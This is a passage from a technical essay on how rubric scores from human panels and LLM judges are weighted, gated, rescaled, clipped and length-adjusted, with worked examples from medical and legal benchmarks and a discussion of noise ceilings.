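Suppose the two dimensions above correlate at 0.5, but 0.2 of that comes from the raters' overall impressions. The formula treats the full 0.5 as real similarity between the dimensions and gives a reliability of 0.73. Counting the 0.2 as error lowers the reliability to 0.60, so adding the second dimension hasn't improved it.

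The technical manual for ROAR, a reading assessment from Stanford University, gives a more general formula that allows for correlated errors, but researchers have to know how strongly the errors correlate to use it. The ICC of the raters' weighted totals doesn't require this, because one rater's general impression appears in those totals as disagreement with the other raters.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be in a study of hearing consultations, *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. An AI system and practising audiologists each handled 58 simulated cases. Two raters from a pool of four specialists scored each consultation without knowing who had conducted it. The composite score is the plain average of three parts.

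| | One rater | Average of two raters |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking and reasoning | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Communication | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis and management | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Composite | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The composite is hardly more reliable than its parts. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the three parts correlated at about 0.8. If errors on the three parts had been independent, the formula would have given the two-rater composite a reliability of about 0.89 instead of 0.73. The errors were probably not independent, because each rater's habits affected their scores on all three parts. One rater put the AI 2.34 points ahead of the humans on the five-point composite and another put it only 0.64 ahead, although they scored partly different cases.

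The ICCs are rough because different pairs of raters scored different consultations, and the researchers had to combine the results from six pairs. Still, the comparison suggests that adding raters improves reliability much more than adding dimensions does. Combining three parts raised the single-rater figure by about 0.03, while adding a second rater raised it by 0.16.

### Important dimensions and reliable ones

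If raters agree about citations but not about reasoning, the organisers could make the total more reliable by giving citations more weight. According to Ofqual's *Estimating the reliability of composite scores*, some examinations in England put more emphasis on components with higher reliability or validity.

Mosier worked out which weights make a total as reliable as possible. A dimension's weight should be inversely proportional to its error variance and proportional to the sum of its correlations with the other dimensions. The second condition is a reason for caution, because it would give very little weight to a dimension that captures something the others miss.

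Kane and Case (2004) studied the trade-off for totals that combine two tests. They compared the observed total with a target total that gives the two tests the weights the designers intended. They found that extra weight on the more reliable test tends to make the total more reliable and, up to a point, brings it closer to the target. Too much extra weight can make the total a worse measure of the target.

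A simple example reproduces the pattern. Suppose citations and reasoning are equally important and unrelated, and the memos' true scores vary equally on both. A single rater's reliability is 0.9 for citations and 0.4 for reasoning. The last column shows the correlation between the observed total and an error-free, equally weighted total.

| Weight on citations | Weight on reasoning | Reliability | Correlation with the intended total |
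|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The most reliable total gives reasoning no weight, and it is the worst measure of what the organisers wanted. A moderate shift of weight towards citations helps. But if four raters scored reasoning instead of one, the original equal weights would give a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.90, which is better than any reweighting can achieve. The organisers would also avoid telling the memos' authors that citations matter more than reasoning. So the weights should normally follow importance, and the organisers should spend their money on the important dimensions that raters find hard to judge.

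Important criteria aren't always the hard ones, at least for LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports from three AI research systems. The criteria, which experts had weighted from 1 to 3, come from ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research.

| Weight | Verdicts compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
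| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting point) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least about the minor criteria, so the experts' weights probably made the totals slightly more reliable than equal weights would have. The exception was the top-ranked system, Gemini Deep Research, for which kappa was lowest on the core criteria, at 0.314. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the best system is the hardest to evaluate consistently. But the judges' raw agreement on that system was highest on the core criteria, at 77.2%, so the low kappa may only mean that the system met most of them.

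The two judges' disagreements also went mostly one way. In 452 of 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked a criterion as met and Claude marked it as not met. Differences in one direction add up over a checklist instead of cancelling out. Claude gave OpenAI's system an average score of 0.62 out of 1, and Gemini gave it 0.77.

### Weighting each verdict by confidence

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, apply reliability weighting to individual verdicts. In their example, an anxious person asks for help with a job interview, and one answer is warm while the other is correct but curt. People preferred the warm answer, but an LLM judge credited the curt one with an empathetic tone. With equal weights, that one doubtful verdict put the curt answer ahead by 4/5 to 3/5.

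Their method asks the judge about each criterion six times, in different words, and takes the majority verdict. A unanimous verdict counts as confident and gets a weight of 1. A split verdict, such as four "met" and two "not met", gets a lower weight. To set the weight, the researchers take about 2,000 verdicts with known labels and measure the gap between the judge's average and the correct answer, 0 or 1. A new verdict's weight is roughly the share of those known cases in which the gap was at least as large as the distance between the new verdict and its own average. With four votes out of six, that distance is 1/3, so if 300 of the 2,000 known cases had a gap of 1/3 or more, the weight would be about 0.15.

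The researchers tested the method with three LLM judges on five benchmarks, checking how often the preferred answer got the higher score. It beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.2% on RubricBench and from 63.3% to 69.8% on ResearchQA. Taking the majority of the six verdicts while keeping equal weights improved accuracy much less, so most of the gain depended on the weights. Some of the gain may again come from breaking ties, which count as half right in this test.

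The rubric affected accuracy far more than the weighting did. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-checked criteria with ones written by a language model, DeepSeek's accuracy with equal weights fell from 78.0% to 50.1%, about the same as guessing. Confidence weights raised it only to 51.5%.

For a panel that wants a fixed reference score, the method has a serious drawback. The weights depend on the answer as well as on the criterion, so two answers to the same question are effectively scored with different rubrics. For example, an answer that meets four of five criteria scores 4/5 = 0.80 if the judge is confident in all five verdicts. If the judge is unsure about the failed criterion and that verdict gets a weight of only 0.15, the same answer scores 4/4.15 = 0.96. The judge may also be most uncertain about subjective qualities such as tone, which may matter a great deal to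 the user. And a judge that gives the same wrong verdict six times will look confident.

The organisers could instead use the same signal to decide which verdicts a human expert should review. When a doubtful verdict concerns an important criterion, a second opinion adds information, whereas lowering the weight only discards it.

### What adding takes for granted

A weighted sum treats equal steps on a scale as equally valuable. On the legal memo's reasoning scale, moving from 0 to 3 adds as much to the total as moving from 7 to 10. But a memo that scores 3 still doesn't apply the law to the client's facts, so the client can't use it.

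A sum also assumes that the value of one dimension doesn't depend on the others. Each mark for clear writing adds 0.2 points to the total whether the advice is right or wrong. But clear writing can make bad advice more dangerous, because the client is more likely to understand and follow it.

The third assumption is compensation, meaning that strength on one dimension makes up for failure on another. Suppose a memo is superbly argued and written but gives a filing deadline that is a month too late, so a client who follows it will lose the case. The lawyers give it 2 for correctness, 10 for reasoning and 10 for clarity. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its total is 6.0, or 60 out of 100. A memo with the right deadline and a 5 on every dimension gets 50.

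Penalties don't necessarily solve this problem. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthBench's scoring as compensatory because it adds positive and negative points without requiring any minimum. On a checklist with 40 available points, a 10-point penalty for the wrong deadline would still leave an otherwise perfect memo with 75 out of 100.

The table shows how the same two memos score under other rules. For the rule based on ClinConsensus, the flawed memo is assumed to meet 18 of 30 criteria and the ordinary one 15.

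| Rule | Flawed memo | Ordinary memo |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 60 | 50 |
| No credit below 10 of 30 criteria, graded credit above | 43 | 29 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 45 | 50 |
| No credit if correctness is below 4 | 0 | 50 |
| No credit if the deadline is wrong | 0 | 50 |

### Gates and geometric means

The last rule is a gate, a pass-or-fail condition that overrides the rest of the score. It suits a fault that makes the work unusable whatever its other merits. A minimum score for a dimension works in a similar way but is less precise, since several harmless slips might give a memo a low mark for correctness.

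A gate that sets the score to zero for a fatal flaw makes the whole score depend on one judgement. Suppose a rater wrongly sees a fatal flaw in 10% of sound memos. For a memo worth 50 points, the gate then adds a typical error of 50 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 15 points. If the flaw lost the memo only 10 points, the same mistakes would add a typical error of 3 points. Organisers can require two raters to report the flaw independently, which cuts false alarms from 10% to 1%. But if each rater also misses 10% of real flaws, the pair will miss 19% of them.

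With a gate, the organisers must also decide whether to apply it before or after combining the raters' judgments, an order that doesn't matter with a weighted sum. Suppose three lawyers would each give the flawed memo 60, but only one notices the wrong deadline. Averaging their gated scores gives 40, a majority vote on the gate gives 60, and letting any one lawyer trigger it gives 0. Anyone can look up a deadline, so the sensible rule here is to check it whenever one lawyer reports an error. For a flaw that nobody can look up, such as reckless advice, the organisers have to decide in advance how many raters must agree.

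The weighted geometric mean is a compromise between a gate and a sum. It raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so the flawed memo gets 2^0.5 × 10^0.3 × 10^0.2 = 4.5 out of 10. A low score reduces the total more than it would in a sum. Raising correctness from 2 to 3 increases the total by 22%, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases it by 5%.

This rule is very sensitive near zero, even on minor dimensions. A memo with 10 for correctness, 10 for reasoning and 0 for clarity scores 0, but raising clarity to 1 brings the total to 63. Two lawyers who differ by that one point on clarity, the least important dimension, would be 63 points apart in total. The result also depends on whether the scale starts at 0 or 1, which designers often choose without much thought.

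### A minimum number of criteria

ClinConsensus tests language models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Zheng and colleagues worried that an answer could collect points for general good practice, such as disclaimers, without dealing with the patient's problem. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria but only 38.8% of the case-specific ones. The benchmark's main score therefore gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria. An answer that meets 10 or more criteria (s) scores (s − 9)/21, so meeting 10 gives 4.8%, 15 gives 28.6% and all 30 gives 100%.

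The threshold is based on answers that physicians wrote for 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians found that these answers met 10.19 criteria on average. Using physicians' answers is better than picking a number arbitrarily, but the median was 9, so at least half of their answers would have scored zero.

Across 11 models, the average share of criteria met ranged from 39.6% to 52.1%, while scores under the threshold rule ranged from 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of this gap comes from the scoring formula. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria, or 15.6 per case. If every one of its answers had met exactly that many, all would have reached the threshold, but the score would still have been (15.6 − 9)/21 = 32%, close to the actual 32.9%. Zheng and colleagues take the gap as a sign that many answers pick up isolated points without reaching the threshold. Some answers do fall just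 short. In 2,608 of the 27,500 combinations of model and case, the answer met eight or nine criteria and scored zero.

The rule also produced the same ranking of the 11 models as the plain share of criteria met. It may still help identify individual answers that are too thin.

A threshold like this still allows compensation, because meeting any 10 of the 30 criteria is enough. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal criteria can't reflect how serious different errors are, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. An answer that meets 25 criteria but recommends a lethal dose would score 76%. Only a gate on the dose, or a penalty too large for other points to outweigh, would prevent that.

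A panel that uses gates should publish the share of artefacts that failed them beside the average score, because an average of 40 could come from a model whose memos are all mediocre or from one that writes excellent memos but gets the deadline wrong in half of them.

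## How totals are rescaled to 0-100

Weighted totals come in many units, from marks out of 10 for the legal memo to checklist points for the answer about the car with three creditors. Some formulas that convert them to a 0–100 scale only change the units, while others can change which artefact ranks first. A reader who sees only a score out of 100 can't tell which kind of formula the organisers used.

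### Multiplying by ten

Multiplying the memo's 0–10 total by ten leaves rankings, correlations and the ICC unchanged. The ICC is a ratio of variances, and multiplying every score by ten multiplies all the variances by 100, so the factor of 100 cancels out.

Errors, however, become ten times larger in points. For the four memos used to calculate the ICC, the standard error of the three lawyers' average, estimated from the variances, is √((0.75 + 1.00)/3) = 0.76 on the 0–10 scale, or 7.6 points on the 0–100 scale. Rescaling doesn't change the panel's accuracy, but readers are more likely to take a gap of 3 points seriously than a gap of 0.3.

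The 0-100 scale also makes the scores look more precise than the lawyers' ratings were, since they gave only whole numbers from 0 to 10. If one lawyer raises a memo's correctness score by one point, the panel score rises by 10 × 0.5/3 = 1.7 points. The smallest change a lawyer can make to one correctness score could therefore reverse a one-point lead on the 0-100 scale.

### Scales that start at 1

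Many rating scales run from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 5. One common way to convert a score is to divide it by the maximum. Another is to subtract 1 first, so that the lowest possible score becomes 0.

| Score on a 1–10 scale | Score/10 × 100 | (Score − 1)/9 × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 44 |
| 7 | 70 | 67 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

Either formula keeps the artefacts in the same order, as long as the organisers use it for all of them. But if a researcher converts the panel's scores with one formula and an LLM judge's scores with the other, the judge would seem up to 10 points too harsh or too generous even if it gave the same marks as the panel. The gap is largest on the worst work.

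The choice of formula matters more on shorter scales. Manuscripts by CoDaS, the AI system that looks for signs of disease in fitness-tracker data, averaged 3.74 out of 5, and those by the weakest competing system averaged 1.63. Dividing by 5 gives 75 and 33 out of 100, while subtracting 1 and then dividing by 4 gives 69 and 16. CoDaS's score is 2.3 times its competitor's with the first formula and 4.3 times with the second, so a claim that one system is "twice as good" as another may reflect only where the scale starts.

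A rubric can also mix scales. Dividing each score by its maximum gives a dimension scored from 1 to 5 a range of only 20 to 100, so it has less influence on the total than a 0–10 dimension with the same weight. Subtracting the minimum from both the score and the maximum before dividing gives both dimensions a range of 0 to 100.

### Rescaling against the rest of the batch

The formulas above use the fixed ends of the scale. Other methods use the scores that happen to be in the batch:

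- **Dividing by the highest score** gives the best artefact 100.
- **Min-max scaling** also gives the worst artefact 0. The formula is (score − lowest)/(highest − lowest) × 100. Paruolo and colleagues describe it as the most common method in indices of countries and universities.
- **Z-scores** measure how many standard deviations a score is above or below the average. Calculating them separately for each rater removes differences in severity, and also differences in how much of the scale raters use.
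- **Ranks** keep only the order in which each rater placed the artefacts.

The table applies these methods to the four memos, whose average scores from the three lawyers were 8, 6, 4 and 6. The last two columns convert each lawyer's scores to z-scores or ranks before averaging them. The z-score column shows 50 + 10z, and the rank column gives 100 to a memo that every lawyer ranked first and 0 to one that every lawyer ranked last.

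| | Multiply by ten | Divide by highest | Min-max | Z-scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 94 |
| Memo 2 | 60 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Memo 3 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 37 | 6 |
| Memo 4 | 60 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Memo 3 gets anything from 0 to 50 for the same work. Its min-max score of 0 means only that it was the worst of the four. If the batch had included a fifth memo with an average of 0, memo 3 would have scored 50.

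Min-max scaling can even reverse a ranking if the organisers apply it to each dimension before adding them up. In this made-up example, two dimensions have equal weights:

| | First dimension | Second dimension | Raw average × 10 | Min-max with X, Y and Z | Min-max with W added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 70 | 50 | 88 |
| Y | 7 | 6.5 | 67.5 | 80 | 80 |
| Z | 4 | 5.5 | 47.5 | 17 | 42 |
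| W | 4 | 0 | 20 | – | 0 |

X beats Y on the raw scores. When the batch contains X, Y and Z, scores on the second dimension run from 5 to 6.5. Min-max scaling stretches those 1.5 points over the full range, so a point on the second dimension counts 3.3 times as much as a point on the first, and Y wins easily. Adding W, a very poor piece of work, widens the range of the second dimension to 6.5 points. The second dimension then has less influence, and X wins again, although the raw scores for X and Y have not changed.

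Paruolo and colleagues see an advantage in min-max scaling when an index appears every year, because it gives each indicator a fixed scale. The scale stays fixed only if the designers keep the same lowest and highest values from year to year. For a rubric, the obvious choice is the lowest and highest scores it allows, here 0 and 10.

Z-scores for each rater are useful when all raters score the same artefacts, but when they score different ones, the method relies on the false assumption that every rater received equally good work. A lawyer given the best memos would look generous, and the correction would lower those memos' scores. Z-scores also magnify small differences for a rater who hardly uses the scale. One of the three psychiatrists in the mental health study gave 332 of the 360 chatbot responses a 2 for boundaries. If the other 28 had all received a 3, that single point would have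 put each of them 3.4 standard deviations above that psychiatrist's average.

Z-scores and ranks, like standardised dimensions, are hard to compare between years because every batch averages 50 on the scales above, however good it is. They suit a competition among artefacts that the same people scored but are a poor choice for a benchmark meant to measure progress.

### Rubrics with negative points

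Checklists with penalties need another decision, because the lowest possible total is below zero. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, give its formula for one response:

score = (points for all criteria met, including penalties) / (sum of all positive points available)

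Penalties can lower the numerator but don't affect the denominator. A response scores 1 if it earns every positive point and incurs no penalties, and it scores below 0 if its penalties outweigh the points it earns.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for its main results. A group of 182 professionals wrote the criteria, 10 to 30 for each of the benchmark's 1,100 finance and law tasks. They first place each criterion in one of six importance bands, then choose a whole number within that band as its weight. Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing the band first reduces noise and inconsistency in the weights.

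| Points | If the criterion describes a merit | If it describes a fault (negative points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | Critically important: the answer fails without it | Critically detrimental: the answer is invalid, harmful or unethical |
| 4 to 7 | Important: makes the answer deeper or more accurate | Detrimental: a significant error in a generally valid answer |
| 1 to 3 | Slightly important: an optional improvement | Slightly detrimental: a minor flaw or irrelevant tangent |

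By these definitions, a fault worth −10 makes an answer worthless or dangerous. But a single merit worth +10 cancels it in the sum, so the scoring is compensatory, like HealthBench's.

Akyürek and colleagues use a different formula to compare models on separate categories, such as legal accuracy or the disclosure of risks. For some questions, all the criteria in a category are negative. The positive points then add up to zero, and the usual formula would divide by zero. Their min-normalised score measures the distance from the worst possible total instead:

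score = (points for all criteria met + total size of all penalties) / (sum of positive points + total size of all penalties)

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth +10, +5, +5 and −8, and a response meets the first two and the last. It earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. HealthBench's rule gives a score of 7/20 = 35%, and the min-normalised rule gives (7 + 8)/(20 + 8) = 54%.

A blank answer earns no points and loses none, so it scores 0 under HealthBench's rule. Under the min-normalised rule, only an answer with every fault and no merits scores 0, so a blank answer scores 8/28 = 29%. A score of 29% under this rule is therefore not evidence of ability.

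The min-normalised score is, however, less sensitive to wording than the score under HealthBench's rule. If the rubric's author replaced the penalty of 8 for giving a wrong deadline with a reward of 8 for not giving one, the min-normalised score would stay at 54%, but the score under HealthBench's rule would rise from 35% to 54% (15/28). Under that rule, an author who phrases criteria as faults will produce lower scores from the same judgements.

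Both rules always give the same order for responses to the same question, but the order can differ when scores are averaged over several questions. Suppose two questions each offer 20 positive points, and only the second has penalties, which total 20 points.

| | Points on first question | Points on second question | Average, HealthBench's rule | Average, min-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 17 | 67.5% | 71.3% |
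| Model B | 16 | 10 | 65.0% | 77.5% |

Model A wins under the first rule and Model B under the second. The min-normalised rule halves the value of each point on the question with penalties, where Model A is stronger.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics for training language models, proposes a stricter formula. It sorts the criteria into groups, and a group earns its points only if the response has every merit and avoids every fault in it. With one criterion in each group, the result is the same as the min-normalised score. Larger groups can change the score a great deal. If the +10 and −8 criteria formed one group and the two +5 criteria formed another, the response above would fail both and score 0 instead of 54%.

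### When to cut off negative scores

A 0–100 scale can't show scores below zero, so researchers clip them, replacing any negative number with 0. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on one question and −0.4 on another. The average is 0.2, and clipping it changes nothing. But if the researchers clip each score first, the −0.4 becomes 0 and the average is 0.4. Clipping each score can raise the average but never lower it, and the increase is largest for the models with the most harmful answers.

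Published descriptions of HealthBench's scoring differ on whether each response's score is clipped or only the average. Shi and colleagues say that a single conversation can have a negative score and that only the average over all conversations is clipped. Akyürek and colleagues, who say they follow HealthBench's method, also clip only the average. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical AI, does the same for HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with 525 cases based on clinicians' queries. However, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents pseudocode as HealthBench's scoring algorithm that clips every response's score. Clipping only the average has more support, and Shi and colleagues attribute it to the official protocol.

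In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps dropping after a joint bleed. The answer from DR. INFO, a medical assistant made by the researchers' company, earns 7 points for mentioning fluids. It doesn't earn the 10 points available for telling the user at once to call for help or the 8 for giving a specific dose, and it loses 10 points for not directing the user to emergency help. The total is −3 out of 25, or −12%. Clipping changes this to 0, which can hide the fact that the penalty exceeded the points earned. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call the emergency team would have raised the score to 17 out of 25, or 68%.

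Ravichandran and colleagues report a score of 0.68 for DR. INFO on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, and compare it with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they clipped every response and OpenAI clipped only the average, the comparison favours DR. INFO, but this is unlikely to explain the whole lead. With a clipped average of 0.68, at most 32% of the answers can have scored zero or less. For the unclipped average to be 0.46, those answers would have to average about −0.69 or lower.

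Clipping each response's score can also give a useless answer and a dangerous one exactly 0. When the score is a training reward, as in the standard formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines, the model then earns no more reward for giving the useless answer instead of the dangerous one.

The organisers must also decide whether to divide by the maximum points before or after combining questions. Suppose a model earns 10 of 20 points on one question and 60 of 60 on another. Averaging the two percentages gives 75%. Adding up the points first gives 70/80 = 87.5%, because the second question has three times the weight of the first. HealthBench averages the percentages, so a conversation with many criteria counts no more than one with few.

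### Dimensions that don't apply

Sometimes a dimension has no score. Suppose a memo gets 8 for correctness and 6 for reasoning, but the client asked for rough notes, so the lawyers decide that clarity doesn't apply. Scoring clarity as 0 would give the memo 58 out of 100, and giving it full marks would give 78. Leaving clarity out and dividing by the remaining weight gives (4.0 + 1.8)/0.8 = 7.25, or 72.5. This is usually the fairest choice, because it scores the memo only on what the lawyers judged, but it changes the weights for that memo. Correctness, for example, counts for 62.5% instead of 50%.

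A score left blank by accident is a different problem, because the dimension still applies. In the example with three lawyers, the order of averaging didn't matter when every score was filled in. Suppose Rater B had forgotten to score clarity. Averaging each dimension first gives 8, 6 and 9, so the panel score is still 76. Calculating each lawyer's total first gives Rater B (3.5 + 1.5)/0.8 = 6.25, and the three totals average 7.4, or 74 out of 100. The first method is better here, because the other two lawyers' clarity scores are the best available evidence about the memo's clarity. It works less well if the missing rater is unusually harsh or generous.

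Dropping a criterion from a checklist shrinks the denominator. An answer with 26 of 40 points scores 65%, but if a rater decides that a 10-point criterion the answer failed doesn't apply, the score rises to 26/30, or 87%. The organisers should decide which criteria apply from the question, before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise a model could gain by avoiding the hard parts of a task. HealthBench's criteria are specific to each conversation, which reduces the problem. *ExecRubrics* mentions another approach, Health-SCORE, which selects the relevant items from healthcare rubrics for each prompt.

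A model may also fail to answer some questions. If it averages 80 on the 90% it answers, its score is 80 when researchers leave out the failures and 72 when they count them as zero. *InclusionMed* retries failed requests, up to ten times on HealthBench Professional, and counts any that remain invalid as failures. This suits users who need an answer every time, but the score then partly measures the reliability of the service and the provider's safety filters.

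### Adjusting for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet criteria, and most rubrics don't deduct points for the reader's time. HealthBench Professional therefore has an official length adjustment. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model with 31 billion parameters, gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is the number of characters in the final answer. The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.9 points out of 100 on the first and 7.8 on the second. The researchers adjust each answer's score, average the adjusted scores, and clip only the average.

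The table shows HealthBench Hard results for four models answering without a separate reasoning stage. The average lengths come from the gap between the two scores.

| | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 4,100 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,700 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,800 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 2,600 |

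KMed-31B drops from first place to third. GPT-5.6-sol gains points because its answers average less than 2,000 characters. With the smaller constant from HealthBench Professional, KMed-31B would still be third with 35.6, just behind Claude Opus 5 with 35.9, and GPT-5.6-sol would be first with 39.6.

The adjustment had a much larger effect in one of the report's training experiments. The researchers trained two models with different rewards. For the first, a judge checked each criterion separately and a formula added the weighted results. For the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. Without the adjustment, the first model scored higher on HealthBench Hard, 56.19 to 50.50. With the adjustment, it fell to 3.82, while the second scored 31.94. Judging from the scores, the first model's answers averaged about 8,700 characters, twice as many as the second's.

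The answers that scored 3.82 met most of what the physicians had asked for, so the low score doesn't mean they were almost worthless. The score combines a judgement of the content with a judgement of how long it takes to read, and the constant sets how much the second one matters. Because short answers get a bonus, an empty answer that met no criteria and incurred no penalties would get 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, not far below Gemma's 18.5. Limiting the bonus to answers that reach some minimum score would prevent this.

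Akyürek and colleagues instead leave the scores unadjusted and plot them against average length, so readers can decide how much they value brevity. They count only letters and digits, because formatting symbols would otherwise make some answers look longer. A benchmark that needs a single ranking can't avoid deciding how much brevity counts, but it can publish both scores and the average length.

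### Rounding and pass marks

Rounding should be the last step. The three lawyers' totals were 8.3, 6.8 and 7.7, which average 7.6, or 76 on the 0-100 scale. Rounding each total first gives 8, 7 and 8, which raises the panel score to 77. *InclusionMed* combines its scores at two decimal places and rounds them only for display, so Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rank second and third with the same printed score of 48.9.

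Gemini 4 Argon is first with 49.1, but reporting scores to even one decimal place makes its lead of about 0.2 points look more solid than it is. The index averages five benchmarks. One of them, PhysicianBench, has 100 cases, and each model attempts each case once. Passing one more case would add 1 point to a model's PhysicianBench score and 0.2 to its index score.

The five benchmarks also calculate percentages differently. HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, whereas a model passes a PhysicianBench case only if it passes every checkpoint. The 100 PhysicianBench cases have 670 checkpoints, an average of 6.7 per case. If a model passed each checkpoint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would score 90 with partial credit but only about 49 without it. Averaging the two kinds of score therefore mixes different units, even though both run from 0 to 100.

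If the organisers change the formula, they should also convert the pass mark to keep the standard the same. With a pass mark of 50%, the response that scored 35% under HealthBench's rule and 54% under the min-normalised rule would fail under the first and pass under the second. On that rubric, 50% under HealthBench's rule is 10 points, which becomes 18/28 = 64% when min-normalised. The organisers should also say whether they round scores before applying the pass mark. If bands are written as 60–74 and 75–84, like those in MedSkillAudit, an unrounded score of 74.6 belongs to neither.

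The rescaling formula can also affect which benchmarks a study includes. *InclusionMed* excluded any benchmark on which three of its eight test models scored at least 85, or on which the models' scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. HealthBench failed on the second criterion. If every rubric in a benchmark had 20 positive points and 8 points of penalties, switching from HealthBench's rule to the min-normalised one would reduce a standard deviation of 5 points to 3.6. The benchmark would then be excluded, even though the models' answers and the judge's verdicts were the same.

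## What a model's agreement with the panel score shows

Once every memo has a panel score from 0 to 100, the organisers can test an LLM judge by having it score the same memos. Suppose its scores correlate with the panel's at 0.6. The judge may be mediocre, or the panel's scores may contain a lot of random error, which no judge can predict. To interpret the 0.6, researchers need to know how high the correlation could have been given that error, and how well another expert's scores would have correlated with the panel's.

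### The noise ceiling

Imagine a perfect judge that gives every memo its true score, T. The panel's score is X = T + E, where the errors, E, are unrelated to the true scores. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because the errors are unrelated to T, the covariance of T and X is simply the variance of T, so:

correlation = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(X)) = √(Var(T) / Var(X)) = √reliability

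Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. In the batch of memos with a true variance of 100 and an error variance of 25, reliability was 0.8, so a perfect judge would correlate with the panel at 0.89. For the psychiatrists' panel, with a reliability of 0.525, the ceiling is 0.72. A judge that reached 0.70 against that panel would be almost perfect, but one that reached 0.70 against a panel with a reliability of 0.95 could still improve considerably, because the ceiling there is 0.97.

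The ceiling is the agreement a perfect judge would reach on average. A judge can exceed it by luck in a small sample or, more seriously, by making the same errors as the panel.

The right reliability coefficient depends on which lawyers scored which memos. If the same lawyers score every memo, differences in their severity don't affect a correlation, so the organisers should use ICC(3,k). For the four memos, that gives a ceiling of √0.875 = 0.94. ICC(2,k) would give a ceiling of 0.89, which is too low.

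If yes-or-no criteria have definite right answers and 10% of the panel's labels are wrong, a perfect judge will agree with only 90% of the labels.

### Correcting for the panel's errors

In 1904, Charles Spearman published a way to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error. This correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the noise ceiling, which here is the square root of the panel's reliability. A judge that correlates at 0.60 with a panel whose reliability is 0.525 would correlate with the true scores at about 0.60/0.72 = 0.83.

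It is easy to put a single member's reliability into this formula instead of the reliability of the panel's average score. If the average score of a three-member panel has a reliability of 0.525, a single member's reliability is about 0.27. Dividing 0.60 by √0.27 gives 1.15, which is impossible for a correlation. With a weaker judge, the same mistake would produce a believable number and might go unnoticed.

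Even with the right reliability, the correction magnifies uncertainty. If the confidence interval for the original correlation runs from 0.45 to 0.72, the corrected one runs from 0.62 to 0.99, and this range ignores any uncertainty in the reliability itself. The correction is also largest for the least reliable panels, so researchers with a poor panel can report a high corrected correlation based on very little information. Publishing the uncorrected correlation and the reliability beside it lets readers see how much of the result comes from the correction.

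Some researchers also divide by the square root of the judge's reliability, meaning how consistently it scores the same memo on repeated attempts. The result describes a judge with no random errors, which is misleading if people will use the judge once per memo, because the scores they get will include those errors.

Like any correlation, the corrected figure does not reflect how severely a judge scores, so a judge with a perfect result could still fail most of the memos that deserve to pass.

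### MedSkillAudit's two experts

*MedSkillAudit* claims that its automated audit agrees with experts better than the experts agree with each other. The audit uses a checking script and an evaluation agent based on Claude to sort add-on skills for medical research agents into four release grades. In the test, two experts scored 75 skills from 0 to 100, and their average score for each skill was the consensus.

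The two experts agreed poorly. Their ICC(2,1) was 0.300, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.49, and their scores for the same skill differed by 13.8 points on average and 50.6 points at most. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of their average is 2 × 0.30/1.30 = 0.46. The consensus scores had a standard deviation of 13.0, so their standard error of measurement is 13.0 × √(1 − 0.46) = 9.5 points, or 9.3 if calculated from the gaps between the two experts' scores.

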